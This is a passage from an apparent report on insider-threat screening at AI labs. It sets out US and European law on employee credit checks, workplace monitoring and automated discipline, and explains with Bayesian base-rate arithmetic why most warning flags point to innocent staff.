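California's law matters more to most AI labs and gives them more freedom. Section 1024.5 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, forbids employers to use a credit report for employment purposes unless the job falls into one of eight categories. One category covers any job that "involves access to confidential or proprietary information", including trade secrets.

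The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the employer must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. But the access doesn't have to be regular, the job can be clerical, and the secret doesn't have to result from significant innovation. A researcher qualifies easily. California has no exemption for people who control security systems, but a security engineer who can open confidential code or weights would probably qualify through that access.

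The office manager is again the difficult case. California exempts managerial positions, but only those covered by the executive exemption in its wage rules, which depends on duties and pay, not job title. A separate exemption applies if she can transfer company money or sign financial contracts for the lab. The lab might also argue that she has access to confidential information because she prepares papers for board meetings. That argument would be stronger than in New York, but if a lab applied it to everyone who enters the building, very little of the ban would remain.

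| Job | New York State | New York City guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher training unreleased models | Probably exempt, through trade secrets | Probably exempt, but the guidance excludes "recipes" and "processes" | Exempt, through confidential information |
| Security engineer controlling access to weights | Probably exempt, through security systems | Not exempt on that ground unless an executive; trade secrets may apply | Probably exempt, through confidential information |
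| Office manager booking rooms and travel | Probably not exempt | Not exempt | Probably not exempt, unless she handles company money or confidential papers |

California's ban covers the use of credit reports but, unlike New York's, is not worded to cover questions the employer asks the employee directly. An employer that breaks the ban may face civil penalties under a state law that lets employees sue on the state's behalf, according to Littler.

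The exemptions, especially in New York, tend to allow credit checks on well-paid researchers, for whom the checks are least useful. A receptionist or cleaner is much more likely to be short of money and could still put a recording device in a conference room, but the law doesn't let a lab check their credit history. For these jobs, the lab has to rely on locked doors, escorts and room searches.

### What an employer may do about debts

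Even when a credit check is lawful, the law limits what the employer can do with the result. Federal bankruptcy law forbids private employers to fire someone, or discriminate against them in employment, solely because they have been bankrupt or failed to pay a debt that the bankruptcy can cancel. The word "solely" weakens this protection, because an employer may have or invent a second reason. Several federal appeals courts have also ruled that private employers may refuse to hire someone because of a bankruptcy, since the part of the law that mentions hiring applies only to government employers.

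The Consumer Credit Protection Act forbids employers from firing someone because their wages are garnished for any one debt. An employer that wilfully breaks this rule risks a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The federal protection ends when wages are garnished for a second debt, though some states offer more protection.

A lab therefore has a weak case for taking an engineer off a sensitive project if its only reason is the engineer's bankruptcy. It has a much stronger case if the engineer has broken an access rule, and then it doesn't need to mention the bankruptcy.

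A credit report does not show bank balances, so an employer or its investigator may try to get them from the bank. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act makes it a crime to obtain a customer's information from a financial institution by deception, for example by phoning the bank and pretending to be the customer. It is also illegal to lie to the customer to get the information, or to ask someone else to get it knowing they will use deception. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. A lab that hires private investigators should ask how they get their information, and be suspicious of any who offer account balances without consent or a court order.

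In 2006, Hewlett-Packard was trying to find out who on its board was leaking to the press, and its investigators impersonated directors and journalists to obtain their telephone records. The company's chairwoman lost her position over the scandal, and Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain has no general ban on employment credit checks. Employers there usually see only public information, such as court judgments for debt, bankruptcies and electoral roll entries, so they learn less about someone's loans than an American employer would. Data protection law requires the check to be proportionate to the risks of the job, which is easier to show for a finance director than for a junior researcher.

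The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies the same test, and member states can add stricter rules for employment. In Germany, an employer can normally ask about someone's finances only if the job involves considerable responsibility for money or a comparable position of trust. Signed consent, which is central to the American system, counts for less in Europe because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer's request.

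### Does credit history predict bad work or misconduct?

The New York City guidance repeats a City Council statement that multiple studies had found no correlation between credit history and job performance. The published research is more mixed.

*Do Job Applicant Credit Histories Predict Performance Appraisal Ratings or Termination Decisions?* (2012), by Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer, supported the Council's view. They compared the credit reports of 178 people in financial services jobs with their later work records and found that the reports predicted neither their performance ratings nor whether the employer dismissed them. A sample of that size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, so the study could easily have missed a weaker one.

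Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues, also in 2012, did find a relationship. They obtained employees' credit scores from the company behind the FICO score and asked supervisors to rate the same employees. Those with higher scores tended to do their tasks better and help more at work. But the scores did not predict workplace deviance, which includes theft and deliberate rule-breaking and is much closer to what a security team cares about. Employers also receive only the list of debts behind the score, not the score itself.

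The best evidence for credit checks comes from *The Relationship Between Financial History and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (2008). Edward Oppler and colleagues used records from a large sample of 2,519 employees whose finances the employer had screened. Those with financial concerns in their history were significantly more likely to commit misconduct at work later. The study measured actual misconduct rather than supervisors' impressions. However, if managers knew who had money problems, they may have watched those people more closely and caught more of their misconduct.

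Ordinary misconduct is also far more common than espionage, and an employee who falsifies expenses because of debt may be nothing like one who would sell model weights to a foreign government. None of the three studies tested whether the two are alike, and a study that did would need a very large workforce to find enough cases of espionage. Oppler's result is therefore a weak reason for an AI lab to treat staff in debt as suspects.

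### Unequal effects

Credit checks are likely to count against Black and Hispanic people more than white people. In 2007 the Federal Reserve reported to Congress on the 2003 credit records of about 300,000 people, which it had matched with data on race. On a scale where 50 is roughly the middle of the population, the average score was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. These figures are credit scores, not employers' decisions, but gaps this large would affect almost any rule that rejected people for bad credit.

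The New York City guidance lists the unemployed, divorced people, survivors of domestic violence, and people with medical bills or student loans among those who suffer most from credit checks, but it gives no figures for them. In an AI lab, the people affected would mostly be support staff and recent graduates.

American civil rights law lets employees challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a racial group, but the employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. Disproportionate exclusion is hard to prove without good data. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the education company Kaplan over its credit checks, the Commission's expert had a panel guess applicants' race from driving licence photographs. The courts rejected the method, and the Commission lost its appeal in 2014.

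Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson (2016), in *Credit Reports as Résumés*, found that state bans on credit checks reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by roughly 7 to 15 percent. They compared states before and after a ban with states that had none. They argue that the bans had this effect because some employers had used credit reports to identify reliable applicants whom they would otherwise have overlooked.

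Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag (2016) used a similar comparison and found that bans raised employment by 2.3 to 3.3 percent in neighbourhoods with low average credit scores. Employers also began to ask for more education and experience. The bans seem to have helped many people with poor credit, but Black workers, a group that legislators wanted to protect, did relatively worse, in line with Bartik and Nelson's result.

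Will Dobbie and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, found that credit records may matter less for jobs than either side of the debate over credit checks assumes. A bankruptcy normally disappears from an American credit report after seven years if the person followed a repayment plan, and after ten if a court cancelled the debts. The researchers used this difference to measure the effect of removing the entry. People's credit scores rose sharply and they borrowed more, but their employment and earnings did not change. Most of the employers in the data were not protecting anything like model weights, and they could also judge people by interviews, references and past work. An AI lab can use all of these too, and it also has years of access records for its own staff.

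## Legal limits on monitoring staff

A lab can use its own access records far more freely than it can use credit reports. American law mostly lets an employer monitor its own systems if it tells staff first. European law also requires the monitoring to be necessary and proportionate. In both places, the rules are stricter for the content of a message than for a record that someone sent it, and stricter still when an employer uses software to judge people.

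### Logging activity on company systems

The main federal law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Its Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of a communication in transit, and its Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to messages that a service is storing. Neither restricts ordinary access logging, because a log entry showing that an engineer opened a file at 3 p.m. is not the content of a message, and the file is on the lab's own system.

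Several states also require employers to tell staff they are monitored. New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022) applies to any private employer with a place of business in the state that monitors employees' calls, email or internet use. It took effect on 7 May 2022, according to JD Supra, which republishes law firms' articles. The rule exempts processes that manage the type or volume of traffic solely to maintain or protect the system, provided they don't target a particular individual. That exemption covers a spam filter but probably not insider monitoring, because the purpose of insider monitoring is to pick out individuals.

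Maine's law is newer and covers monitoring through any electronic device or system. The bill became law without the governor's signature on 11 January 2026, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). JD Supra's *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* gave an expected effective date of around 14 July, but the Maine Department of Labor's *Maine State Labor Standards* (2026) lists 29 July. A San Francisco lab with a researcher working from Portland, Maine, should assume the law covers that researcher.

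| State | How the employer gives notice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York | In writing on hiring, with the employee's acknowledgement, and on a notice at work | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each further offence |
| Connecticut | In writing beforehand, and on a notice at work | Similar to New York's |
| Delaware | Once, with the employee's acknowledgement, or on each day of use | $100 per violation |
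| Maine | At the job interview, before monitoring starts, and in writing every year | $100 to $500 per violation |

*Maine Joins Three Northeastern States in Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring* (Gilligan, Silver and colleagues) reports that many employers give notice of electronic monitoring in every state to reduce the risk of privacy claims. A lab would be wise to do the same. Connecticut lets an employer skip the notice when it has reasonable grounds to suspect certain kinds of misconduct, but New York's rule has no such exception. If a lab gives a general notice at hiring, it doesn't have to alert a suspect later.

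The fines are trivial for a company that pays engineers millions. Employees can't sue under the New York or Maine laws, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Employee Monitoring New York Establishes New Requirements for Employers* (2021) and JD Supra. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues write in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) that employees in both states can sue, but the text of New York's law mentions enforcement only by the attorney general.

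California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has a similar effect. It has required large companies to notify employees since its exemption for staff data expired at the start of 2023, although Gelman and colleagues write that it doesn't. A company must tell employees what information it collects, why, and how long it will keep it. Its use of the information must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes. Employees can also ask to see what the company holds about them.

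In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's similar law require a lawful basis for every use of personal data, so notifying staff is not enough to make monitoring lawful. Consent is a weak basis at work, so a private lab would usually rely on its "legitimate interests". It must show that it has a real interest, such as keeping model weights secret, and that it needs the monitoring to protect that interest. The monitoring is not necessary if a less intrusive measure would work equally well. It must also be proportionate, going no further than its purpose requires, and the employees' interests must not outweigh the lab's.

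A lab must complete a data protection impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment is a written account of the monitoring, the reasons for it, the risks to staff and how the lab will reduce those risks. Systematic monitoring of employees usually requires one. In guidance from October 2023, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office told employers to explain their monitoring to workers and to choose the least intrusive means. In Germany, a lab whose employees have elected a works council normally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance.

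Amazon's French warehouses show how an ordinary log can become excessive monitoring. Workers there used handheld scanners to record each parcel they moved. Amazon needed these records to track its stock, but it also used them to measure the workers. It recorded their pauses, including some of only a minute or so, and flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. The French regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. It accepted that the company could use the scanners to run the warehouse, but objected to such precise measurement and to keeping every worker's figures for 31 days. Amazon disputed the findings.

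If a lab collects access logs to protect model weights and a manager later uses them to see who started work late, the security purpose does not justify that use.

### Reading messages

Federal law gives American employers broad freedom to read work email. The Stored Communications Act exempts the company that provides the service, so a lab can normally open messages on its own mail server. The Wiretap Act allows interception if one party to the communication consents, and employers usually obtain that consent through a policy that staff accept. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, so a lab there also needs consent from any outsiders on a researcher's video calls before recording them.

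The leading European case concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer. His employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. In July 2007 it monitored the account for about a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée. The company fired him for breaking its ban on personal use of its equipment. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages.

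The judgment set out six matters for national courts to examine:

1. whether the employer clearly told the employee in advance that it might monitor communications, and how
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered content or only the flow of messages, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads content
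4. whether a less intrusive method was possible
5. what happened to the employee as a result, and whether the employer used the results for its stated purpose
6. whether there were adequate safeguards, above all against reading content without prior notice

These tests matter to a lab that stores what its engineers type into AI tools. If an engineer's coding agent copied restricted files for no obvious reason, the lab would have a good case for reading that engineer's instructions. Reading everyone's instructions each week to look for unhappy staff would be hard to justify, because the lab would have no particular reason to look at most of them.

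### Filming offices

The Wiretap Act protects conversations, so it doesn't cover a camera above a server room door that doesn't record sound. But an employer that used a hidden microphone to record its staff's private conversations could face the same interception charge as Abdulrahman Alfozan.

State laws limit monitoring in particular places. New York bans video recording in places such as changing rooms. California's AB 1331, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, generally forbids technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Maine doesn't count security cameras as employer surveillance, but it forbids audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home or car unless the job requires it. Gilligan and colleagues think a Maine employer can still ask staff to turn on their video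 for work calls. Leaving a webcam running all day to check that nobody else is in the room would be much harder to defend.

Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting the data that face-recognition cameras and fingerprint locks use. An employee there sued the restaurant chain White Castle, alleging that it had used staff fingerprints for access to pay records without proper consent. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure in 2024 to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers. The company could have used ID cards, and hadn't offered staff a real alternative. A lab could argue more convincingly that it needs a fingerprint lock on a room that holds model weights, since a thief could use someone else's card.

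Continuous filming of staff is hard to justify in Europe. In December 2024 CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined a French property company €40,000 for filming its staff continuously, with sound, and for using software that took screenshots and counted minutes without keyboard or mouse activity as idle. The company said it wanted to prevent theft and measure working time, but CNIL found no exceptional circumstances that justified the filming.

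A hidden camera can be lawful if the employer has a specific reason for it. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager found monthly stock losses of up to about €25,000, hid cameras at the tills for ten days and caught employees stealing. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this because the suspicion was reasonable, the losses were serious and the filming was short and limited to a public area, but it warned that a slight suspicion would not be enough. A European lab that found a recording device behind a television, as OpenAI did in San Francisco, would have good grounds to hide a camera in that room for a few days, but a general fear of spies would not justify hidden cameras in every meeting room.

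### Following personal accounts and devices

A researcher's private email might reveal a bribe more clearly than anything on the lab's systems, but American law protects employees most strongly in their private accounts. The Illinois Right to Privacy in the Workplace Act bars employers from demanding or secretly gaining access to the personal online accounts of employees or applicants, and it protects people who refuse. Employers can still monitor their own equipment. New York has a similar law, and California generally bars employers from asking for personal social media, except for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation.

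An employer also can't get around these laws by using a password it finds. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*, a federal case in New York that Gelman and colleagues discuss, a fitness company believed former employees had taken its business secrets. One of them had left his login details saved on a company computer, and the company used them to read his personal email. The court found that this broke the Stored Communications Act and barred the company from using the emails in its lawsuit. A lab that did the same could lose its best evidence against an employee who had stolen from it.

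A lab can use technical controls to stop its laptops from uploading restricted files to any outside email service, and to record any attempt, without opening the employee's account.

Monitoring personal phones is less straightforward. Maine lets employees refuse to install an employer's data collection or tracking app on their own devices, and forbids the employer to punish them for refusing. Gilligan and colleagues think an employer may still be able to bar those who refuse from using their own phones for work under such a scheme. Issuing a work phone to anyone who handles sensitive research would avoid the problem.

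European data protection law applies even to posts that anyone can read. European regulators advised in 2017 that employers shouldn't assume they may collect an employee's posts just because the profile is public. If a lab received a report that someone had posted a screenshot of unreleased code, it could look at that post, but it would struggle to justify monitoring what all its researchers post about their holidays and friendships.

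### Scoring employees by software

California's SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is the first of these laws to deal directly with firing decisions made by software. The law becomes operative on 1 July 2027, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Early guidance in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* wrongly gives the date as 1 January 2027.

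The law covers automated decision systems, which help or replace human judgement by producing a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and materially affect people. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output misleading, the employer may not use the output to make it.

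When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must also give written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used, with other people's identities removed. If someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the software. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a public prosecutor who sues can also seek punitive damages.

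SB 947 excludes firewalls and "identity and access management tools", so a lab could let software lock an account automatically when it detects a suspicious login. A program that ranks employees by how unusual their behaviour is would be harder to fit into the exclusion, because it evaluates people instead of controlling access. The law doesn't define discipline. Moving an engineer off a project while the lab investigates might count, so having a person corroborate that decision too would be safest.

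Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, calling it overly broad. That bill would have covered independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, whereas SB 947 covers only employees. A lab's contractors can therefore have the same access as its staff but lack this protection. SB 947 also exempts systems that a federal defence or national security contract makes reasonably necessary, but only for work under that contract. For example, a lab couldn't use a military contract to exempt the team that builds its consumer chatbot.

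California's privacy regulator also requires companies to assess the risks before using automated technology for employment decisions, and companies may have to report on their assessments from 1 April 2028, according to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*. Even when a person makes every decision, the assessment duty also covers software that systematically observes employees to infer things such as their reliability or behaviour, as most insider threat programs do.

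From 1 January 2027, another California law, AB 1883, will forbid employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer a person's emotional state. INSA, the intelligence contractors' association, advises using AI to flag changes in an employee's tone. The law could restrict this practice, since reporting that an engineer's messages have become angry is at least close to inferring an emotion. The law has an exception for safety, but its scope is an open question, according to National Law Review, and it may not cover protecting trade secrets.

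The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. But the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. The ban doesn't cover software that infers anger from the words of an email, and California's new law may be stricter on this point.

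The EU's GDPR limits automated dismissal by generally giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. The rule may still apply if a manager approves every recommendation without reviewing it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an insider risk score that a manager always follows. Britain has since relaxed its version of the rule, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

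The AI Act will add more duties. It classes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour as high-risk, and insider threat software probably fits that description. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before they use such a system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

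The Act also bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The text isn't limited to the police, and stealing trade secrets is a crime, so the ban could in principle reach a private employer. The Commission interprets the ban more narrowly in its guidelines, applying it to companies mainly when they act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes, and not to ordinary profiling that a company does to protect its own interests. Under this interpretation, a lab's security monitoring would probably fall outside the ban, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. The riskiest product would be one that uses employees' personality and background to predict which of them will steal. The ban expressly excludes systems that support a human assessment of facts directly linked to a crime, such as a copy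 of the weights on an outside server.

### A test: file access, health and family

Suppose a lab with offices in San Francisco and Berlin runs software that checks the files each researcher opens against their current projects. The software flags a researcher who has opened 40 files from a project she has never worked on.

In San Francisco, the lab may make this comparison if it has told staff about the monitoring, assessed the risks and kept to its security purpose. In Berlin, it also has to show that the comparison is necessary. A regulator might ask why the files were open to her, because closing them to people outside the project would be less intrusive than watching everyone. The lab could answer that researchers need to borrow one another's work and that it has already locked its most sensitive files. The comparison is probably lawful if the lab has also completed an impact assessment,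 agreed the system with its works council and limited who can see the results.

Suppose the lab also wants to include the researcher's sick leave in March and her ongoing divorce in her risk score. The GDPR gives health data special protection, so the lab would need a further legal ground to use the sick leave, and a legitimate interest in security doesn't qualify. Her divorce doesn't have the same special status, but using it would fail the necessity test because it has no bearing on whether her job requires those 40 files.

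From at least 2014, managers at the clothing company H&M's service centre in Nuremberg talked with employees returning from holiday or sick leave and recorded details that included symptoms and diagnoses. They also noted family problems and religious beliefs that staff had mentioned in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, and the company used them to profile employees and make decisions about their jobs. The practice came to light in 2019, when a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for several hours. Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million in 2020. A lab would be building the same kind of file if its managers passed on what they heard in friendly check-ins for use in a risk score.

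The San Francisco office should also exclude the sick leave and the divorce. Federal disability law restricts what employers may ask about health. From July 2027, SB 947 will also forbid employers to use an automated decision system to infer protected characteristics, which include medical conditions and marital status.

An analyst checking a warning may still need to know about an absence. Software might flag a researcher because she opened no files for six weeks and then 40 in a day. Human resources staff can tell the analyst that she was on approved leave, and when, without giving the reason. National Law Review gives a similar example, in which software reports chronic absenteeism and a reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the result.

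## Why most warnings are false, and how to combine signs

Even a lawful and fairly accurate warning sign will mostly flag innocent people, because so few employees are compromised. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are compromised. Its base rate, the share of employees who are compromised, is one in a thousand. The lab watches for a drop in the quality of people's work, a sign that flags 80 percent of the compromised employees (its detection rate) and 5 percent of the innocent ones (its false alarm rate). Both figures are invented, and they are generous, since nobody has shown that any real sign does so well.

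The sign flags four of the five compromised employees and 5 percent of the other 4,995, or about 250 people. Its predictive value, the share of flagged employees who are compromised, is therefore 4 out of 254, or 1.6 percent.

The 80 percent is the chance that a compromised employee gets a flag, but a security team looking at a flag needs to know the chance that the employee is compromised. Stefan Axelsson warned against confusing the two in a 2000 paper on software that detects computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that false alarm rates had improved only slightly, to mostly around one in a hundred and occasionally one in a thousand. For half the flags in the example to be right, the sign could flag only four innocent people, a false alarm rate of 0.08 percent.

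### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. In the example:

1. Before anyone looks at the sign, the odds that an employee is compromised are 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999.
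2. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16.
3. For a flagged employee, the odds become 16 to 999, or about 1 to 62.
4. As a probability, this is 16 / (16 + 999), or 1.6 percent.

The sign multiplies the odds by 16, which is a lot of information. The odds were just very long to begin with.

### Adding a second sign

Suppose the lab also watches for changes in finances, and this sign is equally strong. If the two signs are independent, so that an innocent person with one is no more likely to have the other, the lab can multiply the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 999. That is a 20 percent chance that a person with both signs is compromised. By flagging only people with both signs, the lab would flag about three compromised employees (5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2) and 12 innocent ones (4,995 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 12.5).

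The signs are unlikely to be independent. A divorce, a serious illness or burnout can drain someone's savings and ruin their concentration at the same time. Suppose that 30 percent of the innocent people flagged for their work are also flagged for money. The number of false flags then rises from 12 to about 75, and the likelihood ratio of the money sign, for someone already flagged for their work, is 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 16 for the work sign and 2.7 for the money sign gives about 43 to 999, or a probability of about 4 percent.

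A lab could also flag anyone who shows either sign. It would then miss almost nobody, at the price of many more false alarms.

| Rule | Compromised employees flagged (of 5) | Innocent employees flagged (of 4,995) | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sign only | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Both signs, independent | 3.2 | 12 | 20% |
| Both signs, overlapping among the innocent | 3.2 | 75 | 4% |
| Either sign, independent | 4.8 | 487 | 1.0% |
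| Either sign, overlapping among the innocent | 4.8 | 425 | 1.1% |

The table assumes that the signs are independent among compromised employees, which is also generous. In the six cases described earlier, only Aldrich Ames showed both. If only one of the five compromised employees showed both signs, requiring both would flag one guilty person and 75 innocent ones, a predictive value of 1.3 percent, which is lower than for the work sign alone.

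The either-or rule flags more innocent people as the list of signs grows. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors, each set to flag 10 percent of normal activity, together flagged 47 percent of it for review. Madhav Malhotra's list for AI labs has about eight signs. If each sign independently flagged 5 percent of innocent staff, about a third of those staff would show at least one.

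If the example lab required three independent signs before flagging someone, it would average less than one false flag but miss about half of the compromised employees. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes the general point that as a screening system requires more matching attributes, false alarms fall quickly, but the system eventually stops flagging its targets too.

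### A short list after a leak

Suppose an unreleased training method turns up at a competitor. The lab establishes that 20 people had access to it and that one of them is responsible. The odds for each person start at 1 to 19. Someone who shows the work sign has odds of 16 to 19, or a 46 percent chance of being responsible. If that person also shows the money sign, the chance would rise to 69 percent, even after allowing for the overlap between the two signs.

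The sign is as accurate as before, but it has gone from nearly useless to quite useful because the lab is now applying it to a group in which one person in 20 is guilty. The lab can use it to decide whom to look at first, though a flagged person is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. There is also a one in five chance that the culprit doesn't show the sign.

The 46 percent figure assumes that the culprit is on the list. If there is an even chance that an outside intruder took the method, it falls to 29 percent. The false alarm rate may also be higher than usual on a short list, because people who know they are under suspicion sleep and work badly. Records from before anyone knew of the leak would be better to use. The CIA investigator who reviewed 90 people in one office found so many with problems that none stood out. If half the innocent people on the lab's list showed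 the sign, the sign's predictive value would be only 8 percent.

A lab can keep such lists short by limiting access. If 500 people could open the method's files, the predictive value would be 3 percent, not much better than when screening everyone. So a lab that lets its engineers open most of its code makes theft easier and the thief harder to identify.

### The polygraph table

The best-known published calculation of this kind is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council report that assessed lie-detector tests for screening staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The calculation uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, which is the same base rate as in the example.

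| Test | Spies caught (of 10) | Innocent people flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 5% |
| The example's work sign, in the same workforce | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The committee assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though it thought no polygraph would be that accurate in real screening. The work sign in the example is even more accurate, because it catches the same share of spies with a third of the false alarms. A lab that expects poor work and money trouble to be this accurate is expecting more of them than the committee expected of any real polygraph.

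The committee also compared screening with criminal investigation. It applied a weaker test, one that catches half of the guilty, to suspects who each had a 50 percent chance of being guilty. A suspect who failed had an 81 percent chance of being guilty. When the same test screened a workforce with one spy in a thousand, an employee who failed had a 0.4 percent chance of being a spy. The base rate, or the share of people tested who are guilty, affected these results far more than the test's accuracy or its threshold, the score at which it flags someone.

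A pass is also only weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. With the threshold set to limit false alarms, passing reduces the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.10 percent to 0.08 percent. The committee met officials in several agencies who seemed to believe that a pass cleared a person of suspicion, and it warned that this belief could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

The National Research Council concluded that polygraph screening gave the Energy Department an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies. The department later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false accusations but, as the council pointed out, doesn't make any particular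 accusation more likely to be true. That would require the remaining group to contain a higher share of spies, which is plausible if it consists of the people with the most valuable secrets.

### How many employees are really compromised?

Nobody knows the base rate of insider theft at AI labs, because few cases are known and thefts that nobody noticed are not counted.

The National Research Council could give only a rough upper bound on the rate of serious threats in government agencies. It noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if there were ten times as many serious threats as the press had reported, it thought the rate in security agencies was almost certainly far below 1 percent. It expected a much higher rate for lesser violations, such as telling a spouse something classified. In a lab, too, engineers who keep some code when they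 change jobs are probably far more common than spies, so the lab can't use one base rate for both.

The uncertainty greatly affects the result. The work sign would have a predictive value of 14 percent if 50 of the example's 5,000 employees were compromised, but only 0.3 percent if one was. Most flagged people would be innocent in either case, so a lab doesn't need the exact base rate to know that it shouldn't treat a flag as proof.

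Research on detection software often uses test data with too many insiders, which hides the problem. In the CERT data, 7 percent of the employees in release r4.2 are insiders, as are 99 of the 2,000 in r5.2, which *Insight-LLM* also used. Release r6.2 has five among 4,000, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020). Of the employees flagged by the example's work sign, 55 percent would be insiders in r4.2, but only 2 percent would be in r6.2. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) tested existing detectors on r6.2. One of them missed every malicious user in one series of runs and 95 percent of them in another.

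Even results on r6.2 may understate a detector's false alarm rate. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the simulated employees in the CERT data behave so predictably that the rate could be much higher in a real company.

### Turning signs into a score

Bayes' rule also suggests how to score employees who show several signs. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each sign can add points equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In base 2, a ratio of 16 adds 4 points, and the starting odds of 1 to 999 equal about −10 points. An employee with two independent signs of this strength has −10 + 4 + 4 = −2 points, or odds of about 1 to 4, which is the same 20 percent probability as before.

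Given the overlap between the work and money signs, the money sign adds only 1.4 points for someone already flagged for their work. Ordinary finances should count in an employee's favour. If the signs are independent, normal finances subtract 2.2 points, and someone with poor work but normal finances has a 0.3 percent chance of being compromised. A rule that gave one point per sign would ignore normal finances, count a divorce twice, and treat bragging as equal to copying restricted files.

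Choosing the right points is hard. Eight yes-or-no signs can occur in 256 combinations, and a lab would need to know how common each combination is among both compromised and innocent staff. The National Research Council notes that medical studies of this kind typically use at least several hundred people in each group. No lab has that many known culprits, so labs have to rely on judgement, which can be badly wrong. The FBI once tried to predict which employees would turn malicious. Reidy, of the bureau's insider threat programme, said the resulting system was statistically worse than random, according to an article quoted in *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program* (Schneier, 2013).

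A score can also confuse who someone is with what they did. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) used the CERT data to test whether a language model could tell the days on which an insider did something wrong from the same person's normal days. When the score covered both the employee's profile and their behaviour, it ranked the bad day higher 68 percent of the time. A score based on behaviour alone did so 85 percent of the time, while one based on the profile alone did barely better than chance.

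### Where to set the threshold

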